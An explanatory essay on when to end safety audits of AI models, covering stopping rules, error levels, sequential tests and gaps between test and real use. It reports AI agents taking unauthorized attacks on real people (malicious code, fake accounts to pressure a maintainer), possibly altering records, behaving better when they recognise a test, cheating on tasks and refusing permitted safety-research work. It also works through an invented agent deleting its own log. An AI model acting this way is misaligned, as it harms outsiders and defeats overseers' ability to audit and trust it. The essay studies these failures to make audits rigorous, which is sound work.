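# When to end a safety audit of an AI model that still shows unexplained behavior

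## What an audit leaves unexplained, and what it means to stop

In a safety audit, an AI model's developer or an outsider investigates the model and states a judgment about its safety. Most models audited today are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text of their own. Companies increasingly run them as agents that work through long tasks alone, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Auditors gather evidence for and against a claim about the model, for instance that it will not attack computers outside its assignment. If the evidence is good enough, they sign a certificate that records the supported claim, the use of the model it covers, and when the certificate expires.

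No standard yet exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "audit" for work by outsiders with deep access to a company's non-public information. But a developer's own safety team faces the same difficulty, because some behavior is nearly always still unexplained at the end of the work and somebody has to decide whether to sign off anyway.

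### What auditors do, and what they can see

Most audit work is behavioral testing, in which auditors repeatedly put the model in a situation and record what it does. Some tests measure what a model can do, and others measure whether it will misbehave when it has the chance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, considers the second kind a much harder scientific problem. In July 2026, AISI ran several models on the same cybersecurity challenge, for a total of 122 runs, with live internet access. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

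In adversarial probing, or red-teaming, auditors look for prompts or slight changes of input that make a model's safeguards fail. Sometimes they also ask the model about its faults. How reliable the answer is depends on the model. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a set of models built for scoring audit methods, each trained to have a hidden behavior. The models often admitted the behavior when asked directly, so the researchers then trained them not to, because auditors worry about models that conceal their faults.

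A language model turns input into output through many layers of arithmetic. Auditors with the right access can examine the intermediate numbers, called activations, as well as the text. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) surveys the techniques. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a layer's activity into features that people can interpret more easily. They can also use steering vectors to push the activity in a chosen direction and see how the output changes.

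Finally, auditors review records of how the model was developed, along with logs of its earlier tests and daily use. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's assessment of its own model Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on the model's training environments and on the monitoring of its training data.

How much of this an auditor can do depends on access. With black-box access, auditors send inputs and read outputs, and Brundage and colleagues note that most outside evaluations still work this way. With white-box access, they can also see everything inside the model, including the weights (the numbers it learned in training), the architecture and the internal computation, as well as the training data. Gray-box access lies in between and often includes the chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers). But Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has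 audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than an auditor with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

### Three kinds of remainder

Of the things an audit leaves unresolved, unexplained behavior draws the most attention. Behavior is unexplained when the auditors have not established its cause. In the worst of AISI's ten runs, for example, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into approving it. When the institute disclosed this in August, its researchers were not yet sure at what point the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

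In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task in simulation just before the attack. The model resumed from a summary of earlier work, which they edited to add more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four such edits, the model said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack was harmful and out of scope. With sixteen edits, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

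The investigators learned a good deal about when the behavior occurs, but they have only a hypothesis about why. They suspect that training rewarded finishing the task so strongly that the model's reasoning favors whatever conclusion lets it continue, but they call their evidence relatively indirect because they lacked information about the training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, thinks a root-cause investigation needs: running the models again in similar situations, full transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, researchers would also retrain the model without parts of that data to see whether the behavior disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

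Untested situations leave a gap between the conditions of the test and the conditions of use, rather than an odd event to explain. The findings of Järviniemi and colleagues come entirely from cybersecurity challenges, so they offer no evidence on how the model behaves when it books travel or manages a database. Short reviews also leave gaps. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before wider use inside the company, but the most concerning behaviors emerged only afterwards, in monitored use. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the company had found long, networked tasks hard to test in so short a period. Until recently, outside evaluators also often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research objects in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful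 external testing* (2026) that serious incidents can arise much earlier in development. Testing under new conditions, and then watching the model in use, shrinks these gaps.

The last kind is undecoded computation, internal activity whose role nobody has worked out. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models identical tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognized the user. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models. If newer models still distinguish between users, they do it in their activations, and auditors would have to intervene on those because reading the transcript would not help.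 This example began with a visible effect, so it overlaps with unexplained behavior, but most of a model's undecoded computation has no effect that anyone has noticed. Some of it may never matter, but some could be a backdoor, a hidden response that only a particular phrase sets off.

One AISI result shows that evidence about one kind of unexplained behavior helps little with another. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack an uninvolved third party. Mythos 5 went as far as trying to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The drop may reflect progress in alignment, which AISI (2026) explains as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. It may also reflect awareness of the test, because the newer Anthropic models suspected they were in an alignment test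 far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Ten thousand more runs of the same scenarios would make the 0.3% figure more precise but would not settle that disagreement. Training records could show whether the developer had changed anything relevant to such attacks. Running the models in scenarios they do not recognize as tests would show whether they still behave well. If researchers could find the internal signs of "this is a test", an experiment that suppressed them would test the mechanism directly. The unexplained behavior here is good behavior, but a low failure rate with an unknown cause also needs explaining if the claim is about what happens outside the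 test.

### Three ways an audit can end

An audit can end with the claim supported, refuted, or left undecided because time, money or access ran out. Refutation is usually the easiest to recognize. A single attack on a real maintainer refutes the claim that a model never attacks outsiders, and a rate of 60% in simulation refutes any reasonable claim that such attacks are rare under those conditions. Support is harder to recognize because it rests on not having found failures, so auditors need some measure of how easily they could have missed one.

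Audits can miss a fault that the model has, or raise a false alarm by reporting one that it doesn't have. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests, and it found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth case, which was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and closer review of those found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Millions of the flags were therefore false alarms, which a person or a model had to review.

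The error level, written alpha, is the highest probability that auditors will allow of supporting a claim that is false. Where the claim is that a fault is absent or sufficiently rare, supporting it falsely means missing the fault, so alpha is a limit on missed faults. Suppose a model misbehaves at the pooled rate from AISI's challenge, 10 runs in 122, and suppose the runs are independent. One run looks clean with probability 112/122. Ten in a row look clean with probability

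(112/122)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43.

An auditor who stopped after ten clean runs would have more than a 40% chance of missing this fault. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 36 runs, or about 3,000 for a fault that appears once in a thousand runs. These figures apply only to the kinds of situations sampled in the runs, so a small alpha for cybersecurity challenges offers no protection in untested situations.

Many real investigations end undecided, often more because of time limits than because of the evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined risks from agents inside four companies during a one-month window. Later that year, METR investigated an incident in which some 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts. Most were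 far too long for a person to read, so the investigators used AI agents for much of the reading.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its answers as preliminary. The investigators could not rule out that the attacking agents had altered some records, or that the AI model reading the records for them had misled them. They did not know why a large share of two batches of agents stopped at the same moment on July 12. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training in teamwork could explain why the agents took instructions from one another, but that question was outside the investigation's scope. The analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, and *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) discusses at length the doubts that remained after it.

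Given those doubts, METR did not declare the model safe. The central mistake an auditor can make is to report a claim as supported when the audit left it undecided. The mistake is easy to make because "we found no failures" is true in both cases. That result is very weak evidence after ten runs and may be strong evidence after 3,000, but a reader who sees only that sentence cannot tell which it is. Worse, if finding nothing counts as support, the auditors who look least will report the best results. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date, and this mistake would reward teams for giving in to it. They also warn of an expectations gap, familiar from financial auditing, between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditors agreed to check.

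The mistake of treating an undecided claim as supported also tends to last. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, stresses that audits only produce information on which others must act, and do not ensure accountability. People who read "undecided" can pay for more tests or restrict the model's use, while those who read "supported" deploy it and stop looking. Treating an undecided claim as refuted can delay a developer by months, but it at least gives someone a reason to keep testing.

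Some findings do not clearly support any one verdict. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed instances. However, two of the models frequently refused to take part in the research. A refusal is not sabotage, but it doesn't show how the model would have done the work. The result is therefore evidence only about the runs in which the models did the work. Whether they would have sabotaged the research in the other runs is unknown, and a certificate would have to distinguish between the two groups of runs.

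### Which remainder is tolerable

Auditors cannot explain everything a present-day model does. Tlaie and Farrell point out that even developers have limited insight into their models' internal mechanisms, and that outside tests cannot capture the full range of possible outputs. Some behavior changes with who the user appears to be and leaves no trace in the model's reasoning, and Steinhardt told Krywko of this problem, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." A stopping rule, which sets when the evidence or the budget ends the investigation and with what verdict, therefore cannot require complete explanation, or nobody could ever sign off. It has to distinguish the unexplained behaviors that undermine the audit's claim from those that don't.

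Three established practices deal with parts of this problem. Sequential testing, from statistics, helps auditors decide how much evidence is enough by letting them check results as they arrive and stop once the error level permits a verdict. Coverage criteria, from software engineering, list the program parts or conditions that testers must reach before testing counts as complete. Of the three practices, they bear most directly on untested situations. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Reviewers judge whether the argument holds, including whether it holds with some doubts knowingly accepted.

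An audit can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Three thousand clean runs of a single scenario may meet the statistical standard but leave almost every other scenario untested. Running many different scenarios once each can easily miss a fault that appears in one run out of twelve. Even when both kinds of evidence are sound, the argument built on them fails if the model behaved well only because it recognized the test.

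## Fixing the claim, the tolerable rate and the stopping rule in advance

Before testing starts, auditors need to decide what they want to show and which results would show it. Their plan states the claim, the conditions of use, the tolerable rate (the highest frequency of a given failure that the body setting the standard will accept), the error level alpha and the budget. They derive the stopping rule from these, including the verdict they will give if the budget runs out before the results settle the claim.

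In an invented example, a company wants to sell a coding agent that works unattended on customers' software. The agent logs every command it runs, and customers need the log to find out what happened when something breaks. The auditors therefore test the claim that the agent deletes its own log in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. They set alpha at 5% and have money for 3,000 runs.

The auditors still have to define the terms of this short claim, including whether clearing out month-old entries counts as deletion and what counts as a run. The length of a run matters because an agent that works for eight hours has more chances to delete something than one that works for ten minutes. OpenAI, which paused internal use of a long-running model after several incidents, now holds that an evaluation should match real runs in length as well as in the mix of situations. *When Compliance Data Masquerades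 as Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about self-driving cars, where a crash count can't be used to estimate risk without the number of miles driven.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the agent deletes its log with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent at the tolerable rate should rarely pass, so the auditors want this chance to be at most alpha:

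(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

With α = 0.05 and p = 0.001, this comes to 2,995 clean runs. With α = 0.01, it comes to 4,603. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the number of clean runs needed at 95% confidence is about 3/p.

The 95% means that the procedure would pass at most 5% of agents with a rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse. It is not the probability that an agent that passed is safe, because that also depends on how plausible its safety was beforehand.

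The formula also assumes that the auditors notice every failure. If the software that reads the transcripts misses half of all deletions, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 looks like 1 in 2,000, and the audit needs 5,990 clean runs. The runs can also fail to be independent. Three thousand runs made up of 30 tasks repeated 100 times each may contain much less information than runs of 3,000 different tasks.

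### Two deletions in 3,000 runs

In the invented audit, the agent deletes its log in 2 of the 3,000 runs, and nobody can establish why. The observed rate of 0.67 in 1,000 is below the tolerable rate, but that isn't enough for the auditors to sign, because an agent with a much higher true rate could also have produced only two deletions. They therefore calculate the 95% upper bound, which is the true rate at which two or fewer deletions in 3,000 runs would have a probability of just 5%. It is about 2.1 in 1,000, or about twice the tolerable rate.

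Zero deletions would have supported the claim, and seven or more would have refuted it, since an agent at the tolerable rate produces that many only about 3% of the time. Two deletions leave the claim undecided. To support a bound of 1 in 1,000 despite those two, the audit would need about 6,300 runs in total with no third deletion.

Whether 1 in 1,000 was a sensible limit depends on how much customers use the agent. At a million runs a day, the agent would delete about 670 logs daily at the observed rate and 2,100 at the upper bound. Even an agent that passed with no deletions might delete nearly 1,000 logs a day. If the company can tolerate only one deletion a day, the rate must be below 1 in a million, which takes about three million runs without a deletion to show.

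### Changing the rule after seeing the results

If the auditors respond to the two deletions by adding 3,300 runs and signing if no third deletion occurs, they raise the chance of passing a bad agent above 5%. Two deletions in 6,300 runs would satisfy a 5% test planned at that size, but the auditors would also have signed after 3,000 clean runs, so a bad agent has two ways to pass. An agent with a true deletion rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 passes the original test 5% of the time, and about another 3% of the time it fails that test but passes the extended one. The real error rate is therefore about 8%, and it rises with every further extension. Auditors who look at the data repeatedly need sequential testing methods to control it.

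Restarting the count from zero doesn't help, because two independent attempts at 5% each give the same agent nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one. Auditors who expect to want a second attempt can split the error level in advance, with 2.5% for each, but each attempt then requires 3,688 clean runs.

Changing the tolerable rate is worse. If the auditors raise it to 2.5 in 1,000 after computing a bound of 2.1, the agent passes because they chose a threshold it would pass. Redefining the failure has the same effect. If both deletions happened when the disk was nearly full, someone might propose excluding such runs as unrealistic. The exclusion might be reasonable, but it was proposed after looking at the two failures, and the auditors could probably have found some excuse for any two failures. They need new runs to test the new definition.

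The company could have avoided some of this with a different plan. A test that allows up to two deletions in 6,300 runs has the same 5% error level as one that allows none in 2,995, if the auditors choose it beforehand. The larger test takes about twice as many runs, but a good agent is more likely to pass it. An agent with a true deletion rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the tolerable rate, passes the smaller test only 74% of the time and the larger one 97% of the time.

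Committing in advance is practical at the scale of a commercial release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI's researchers fixed their predictions of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave before they could see any real usage data.

### Claims that a capability is absent

Auditors can apply the same reasoning to a model's capabilities. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) defines a capability as absent when the model's success rate p at a dangerous task is below a safety threshold p₀. The test assumes that p is at least p₀, and rejects that assumption only if the model succeeds too rarely in n trials for it to be plausible. The paper derives exact tests for small samples, and a sequential version that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

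Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also provide corrections for testing many capabilities at once. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides alpha by the number of claims. With ten capabilities and a threshold of 1 in 1,000, each claim requires 5,296 clean trials instead of 2,995. Auditors need the correction if they will publish whichever of the ten claims pass. They don't need it if they will sign only when all ten pass, because any capability that is present still has at most a 5% chance of being missed by its own test.

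Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied the tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little data for the thresholds their policy claims implied. Under the formula, for example, fifty failed attempts at a task rule out success rates above about 6% but not lower ones, so they only weakly support a claim such as "the model cannot do this".

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on a model's capabilities, because somebody may later find a better prompt or give the model better tools. The result of the statistical test holds only for the prompts and tools used in the trials, so the claim should name them.

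### Letting an authority set the rate

A developer who chooses its own tolerable rate has an incentive to choose a lenient one. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority first set the acceptable failure probability and the operating domain, the range of inputs over which the limit must hold. The developer then computes an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is no higher than the authority's limit. Levy and Perl compare the authority's step to setting a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. They note that no major regulatory framework for AI yet states an acceptable risk as a number.

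Their measurement method, RoMA, uses only the confidence scores a model outputs, so it needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many small random changes to an input and records the model's confidence in the strongest wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the curve gives the probability that a wrong answer's score would cross the failure threshold. RoMA can therefore estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample. On small collision-avoidance networks, where exact calculation is possible, its estimates were within 1% of the true values.

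A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. Even if every sampled input shows no risk, getting the margin down to 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million inputs, 500 times as many as the zero-failure formula requires. Levy and Perl's worked example, an automatic braking system, uses aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. If one treats that limit as a probability per input, the same inequality at 99% confidence requires more than 10¹⁸ inputs. The example is a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl have not certified a real system.

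The formal guarantee requires confidence scores to follow a bell curve, but Levy and Perl report that language models' scores often fail the test for this when the random changes are typing errors. The estimates were still accurate to within 0.17 percentage points in one exhaustive check. It is also unclear which confidence score would represent "the agent deletes its log" after several hundred commands. For AI agents, the separation of roles seems more useful than the measurement method, since an authority can set a tolerable rate for a log-deletion test that only counts failures.

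### Whether the test resembles use

All these bounds apply only to runs like those in the test. Suppose both of the coding agent's deletions did come from a nearly full disk, though the auditors don't know this, and 30 of the 3,000 test runs had one. The agent then deleted its log in 2 of those 30 runs. If a fifth of customers' runs have a nearly full disk, the agent deletes its log in about 13 of every 1,000 runs, or 13,000 times a day. That rate is well above the upper bound of 2.1 in 1,000, which was calculated correctly but holds only for the test's mix of runs.

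In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proves that no method of estimation can fully correct for triggers that are much rarer in testing than in use. If a trigger that always causes a failure is present in 1 of 100,000 test inputs but half of real ones, there is a 97% chance that auditors will not see it in 3,000 test runs. By Srivastava's bound, any estimate of the failure rate in use is then wrong by at least 12 percentage points on average in the worst case. Some triggers are so well hidden that choosing each input in light of earlier answers does not help either. More runs help only if the trigger is common enough in testing. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski show that when a claim covers several environments, the number of tests needed depends on how much the environments differ.

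Unlike with cars and aircraft, testing a language model can itself trigger the behavior under audit. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, they rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for random guessing. In each commercial family, the newest model did best.

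A model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covers one task, so the exact sizes of these effects may not hold up. By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results a lot, in opposite directions depending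 on whether the stated purpose was correct.

An auditor therefore can't assume that test awareness makes the model look safer than it is and adjust the result to compensate. The zero-failure formula has no term for the difference between test and use, so someone has to measure that difference for the model being audited. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that this measurement is missing for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but said little about how the model would have behaved without that awareness. In at least one case, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

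The best remedy so far is to build the test from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write its own. Researchers measure how often the new answers show misbehavior and compare that rate with the rate after release. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst ones by a factor of roughly 10. GPT-5.2 classified real traffic as a test 5.4% of the time and simulated traffic 5.1% of the time, but it almost always recognized traditional evaluations. For coding agents, another model imitates the tools. When that model had enough information about the original run, its imitations were nearly indistinguishable from the real tools.

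Auditors can use these error factors to make a rough correction. To support a rate of 1 in 1,000 in use, auditors who expect the simulation to be off by a factor of 1.5 should test for 1 in 1,500, which takes about 4,500 clean runs. Guarding against a tenfold error takes about 30,000. Outside auditors usually lack recent customer data. OpenAI tried a public collection of chats, WildChat, as a substitute, and the resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for the company's own data. A first-of-its-kind agent has no past traffic to replay, so its auditors would need another way to argue that the simulation resembles real use.

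### What failure-free running cannot show

Some failures are so serious that the tolerable rate is far below 1 in 1,000. In commercial aviation, a failure that would bring down an aircraft must occur less than about once in a billion hours of flight. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* why nobody demonstrates this by testing. If a system has run for n hours without a failure, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without one is only about 50%.

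If we treat every failure rate as equally likely before testing, the probability of surviving t more hours after n hours without a failure is n/(n + t), which is one half when t equals n. To be 95% confident of no failures in the next t hours, we would first need 19t hours without one. Even 50% confidence of no failures in a billion hours would take a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. Developers can shorten the wait by running many copies of an AI agent in parallel, but at a dollar an hour the testing would still cost a billion dollars. The tests would also have to resemble actual use.

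OpenAI's simulation has a practical limit too, and cannot measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rarer behavior with fewer runs by working in stages. At each stage, they rank responses by severity, keep the most severe fraction, and generate new prompts near those that produced them. If each stage keeps a tenth of the responses, and half the responses after three stages show the behavior, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. As few as 200 runs were enough for an estimate.

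This method works for behavior that comes in degrees, such as the excessively long answers that Eshra and colleagues studied. The log deletions would be harder to handle. Unless the auditors find some way to measure near misses, they can't tell how close an agent that kept its log came to deleting it. The method also uses artificially generated prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn that its probabilities don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

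### Combining prior confidence with clean runs

Aircraft makers do reach a billion hours, because they start with good reasons to think the software has no critical faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that prior confidence with failure-free running. Suppose engineers are 95% confident, before testing, that a system has no critical fault. The method spreads the other 5% over possible failure rates in the least favorable way, then calculates the chance of further failure-free running.

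| Confidence beforehand that there is no fault | Chance of another n clean hours | Chance of another 10n clean hours |
|---|---|---|
| None (all failure rates equally likely) | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 95% | at least 98.7% | at least 96% |

Bloomfield and Rushby write that 95% confidence justifies expecting about ten times as many clean hours as have been observed. They add that a manufacturer can begin with a few aircraft for a few months and use their record to justify the next step. Perhaps 10,000 hours of initial testing would then be enough, since the manufacturer doesn't need assurance for the aircraft type's whole lifetime on the first day.

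Most of the confidence in the last row comes from the prior. Engineers who were justifiably 95% sure that the system had no fault could have said before the first test, with 95% confidence, that it would never fail. If the prior is unjustified, the whole calculation is therefore worthless. Bloomfield and Rushby require such a prior to rest on near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how its designers dealt with them, and nobody understands a large trained network that well.

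A good record from earlier versions of a model is weak justification for a prior, since further training can change behavior drastically. Attacks in AISI's simulations nearly disappeared from one version of Mythos to the next, and an increase is just as conceivable. Knowledge of a model's mechanisms might one day support a prior, at least for narrow claims. At present, the most convincing justification comes from ordinary software around the model. If the coding agent writes its log to storage where it has no permission to delete files, engineers can verify the permission system by conventional means and be justifiably confident that the agent won't delete the log. The claim is then about the whole product, not about whether the model would delete the log if it could.

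Conservative Bayesian inference does not help the auditors assess log deletion in the agent as they tested it. The agent has failed twice, so they already know that the fault exists.

### When another test is worth its cost

Economists and statisticians would instead set the budget by testing for as long as the next test is expected to prevent losses greater than its cost. Suppose the auditors of the coding agent also worry that it might overwrite customers' backups. The first 3,000 runs could not have revealed this fault because none of the test projects had backups. The auditors think there is a 10% chance that the fault exists and shows up in 1 in 1,000 runs. It would cost $500,000 if it reached customers, but the company could fix it at little cost if the auditors found it first. A batch of 1,000 runs costs $5,000 and has a 63% chance of revealing the fault if it exists.

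The first batch is worth 0.10 × 0.63 × $500,000, or about $31,600, so the auditors should run it. If it is clean, the probability of the fault drops to 3.9%, and the second batch is worth $12,400. If that is also clean, the probability drops to 1.5% and a third batch is worth only $4,700, so they should stop. By then they will have done 2,000 runs, fewer than the 2,995 that a 5% error level requires.

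The rule can also stop testing because the tests are too weak to find the fault. If the fault appears in one run in a million, a batch of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it and is worth about $50. The auditors would then stop before running any tests, and the fault would be as likely as before. Stopping may be the right use of their money, but they should report that the claim remains undecided. Looking only one batch ahead can also be a mistake, because a thousand batches together may be worth their cost even when the first alone is not.

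When to stop also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were $50 million instead of $500,000, the auditors should continue through seven clean batches instead of two. If the loss has no upper limit, the expected loss may be infinite even when the probability of the fault is tiny, and then the auditors could never stop under the rule. If nobody knows the worst case, the number of tests depends on a guess, and a company that wants to release its product can guess low. For claims about catastrophic behavior, a tolerable rate set by an outside authority is safer than this calculation. For the coding agent, the company could cap the loss by keeping a second backup that the agent cannot reach, and the calculation would then work again.

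## Sequential testing: stopping as soon as the evidence allows

Auditors rarely wait for the last run before they look at the results. They will want to stop if a coding agent deletes its log three times in the first hour, rather than pay for another 2,900 runs, and the developer will ask why testing continues after thousands of clean runs. But the 5% error level of the log-deletion audit holds only if the auditors look once, after a number of runs they fixed beforehand. Sequential tests maintain that error level however often the auditors look.

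### Why repeated looks at a p-value mislead

The auditors are trying to reject the null hypothesis that the agent deletes its log in at least 1 in 1,000 runs. The p-value is the probability that an agent with exactly that deletion rate would delete its log no more times than the auditors observed. If they calculate the p-value once, at the planned end of the test, and sign off only if it is 5% or less, an agent that deletes its log in at least 1 in 1,000 runs will pass at most 5% of the time.

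Suppose the auditors instead calculate, after every run, the probability that an agent with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have made so few deletions, and sign the first time it drops to 5%. They will sign at run 2,995 if there have been no deletions, or at about run 4,740 if there has been one, 6,290 if two and 7,750 if three. Such an agent has a 5% chance of passing by run 2,995, 7.6% by run 4,740, 9.4% by run 6,290 and 10.8% by run 7,750.

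The chance of a false rejection keeps growing because the p-value rises and falls as results arrive, and the auditors need only one dip below the threshold to reject. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains that with most ordinary tests, a researcher who continues long enough is certain to reject a true null hypothesis. *p-value peeking and estimating extrema* (2020) traces the usual name for this, "sampling to reach a foregone conclusion", to a 1954 paper by Anscombe.

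Checking results repeatedly can produce many more false positives, even at realistic sample sizes. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, studied companies that compare two versions of a web page and watch the results live. With 10,000 observations, watching this way can more than double the false positive rate. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulation of surveys in which people chose between profiles at random, so there was no real effect. Checking an ordinary p-value after every ten respondents severely inflated the false positive rate, while a test designed for repeated checks kept it below 5%.

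Nobody can detect peeking from the final data alone. Two deletions in 6,300 runs look the same whether the auditors planned 6,300 runs or stopped there because the p-value had just dipped. Ramdas and Wang think a ban on peeking is unenforceable and prefer methods that remain valid when people peek.

### Wald's two boundaries

Abraham Wald published the classic method, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945, and factories used it for quality control. It compares two specific hypotheses. After each observation, the tester multiplies a running score by the probability of that observation under the alternative hypothesis, divided by its probability under the null hypothesis. The tester stops and rejects the null hypothesis if the score rises to 1/α, or stops without rejecting it if the score falls to β, the highest acceptable probability of giving up when the alternative is true.

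Ramdas and Wang illustrate this with a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the score by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. With both error probabilities at 5%, the boundaries are 20 and 0.05. The best test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses. In 10,000 simulations, Wald's test needed an average of about 138 tosses when the coin was fair and 139 when it was biased. The average was 76 when the true probability of heads was 65%, and 235 when it was 55%, halfway between the two hypotheses. Wald proved that for two simple hypotheses like these, no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average.

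For the coding agent, the null hypothesis is a deletion rate of 1 in 1,000, and the auditors could choose 1 in 5,000 as the alternative. Each clean run multiplies the score by 0.9998/0.999, or about 1.0008, and each deletion multiplies it by 0.0002/0.001, or 0.2. Two deletions within about the first 280 runs would take the score below 0.05 and end the test.

However, ending at the lower boundary wouldn't refute the auditors' claim. It would be good evidence that the agent deletes its log more often than once in 5,000 runs, but an agent that deletes it once in 2,000 runs still meets the standard, so the verdict would be "undecided".

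### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

Wald's method gives the auditors one planned rule for stopping, while an e-process lets them stop for any reason, including one they hadn't thought of when they started. An e-process is easiest to understand as the wealth of someone who bets against the null hypothesis.

The bettor starts with $1 and stakes everything on each run, at odds that would be fair if the agent deleted its log in exactly 1 in 1,000 runs. If the bettor believes that the true rate is 1 in 5,000, the best bet multiplies the money by 0.9998/0.999 after a clean run and by 0.2 after a deletion. This is the same score as in Wald's test. For an agent at 1 in 1,000, the expected multiplier is

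0.999 × (0.9998/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.9998 + 0.0002 = 1.

On average, the bettor therefore gains nothing against an agent at the tolerable rate and loses money against a worse one. Large winnings are then evidence that the agent's rate is below 1 in 1,000.

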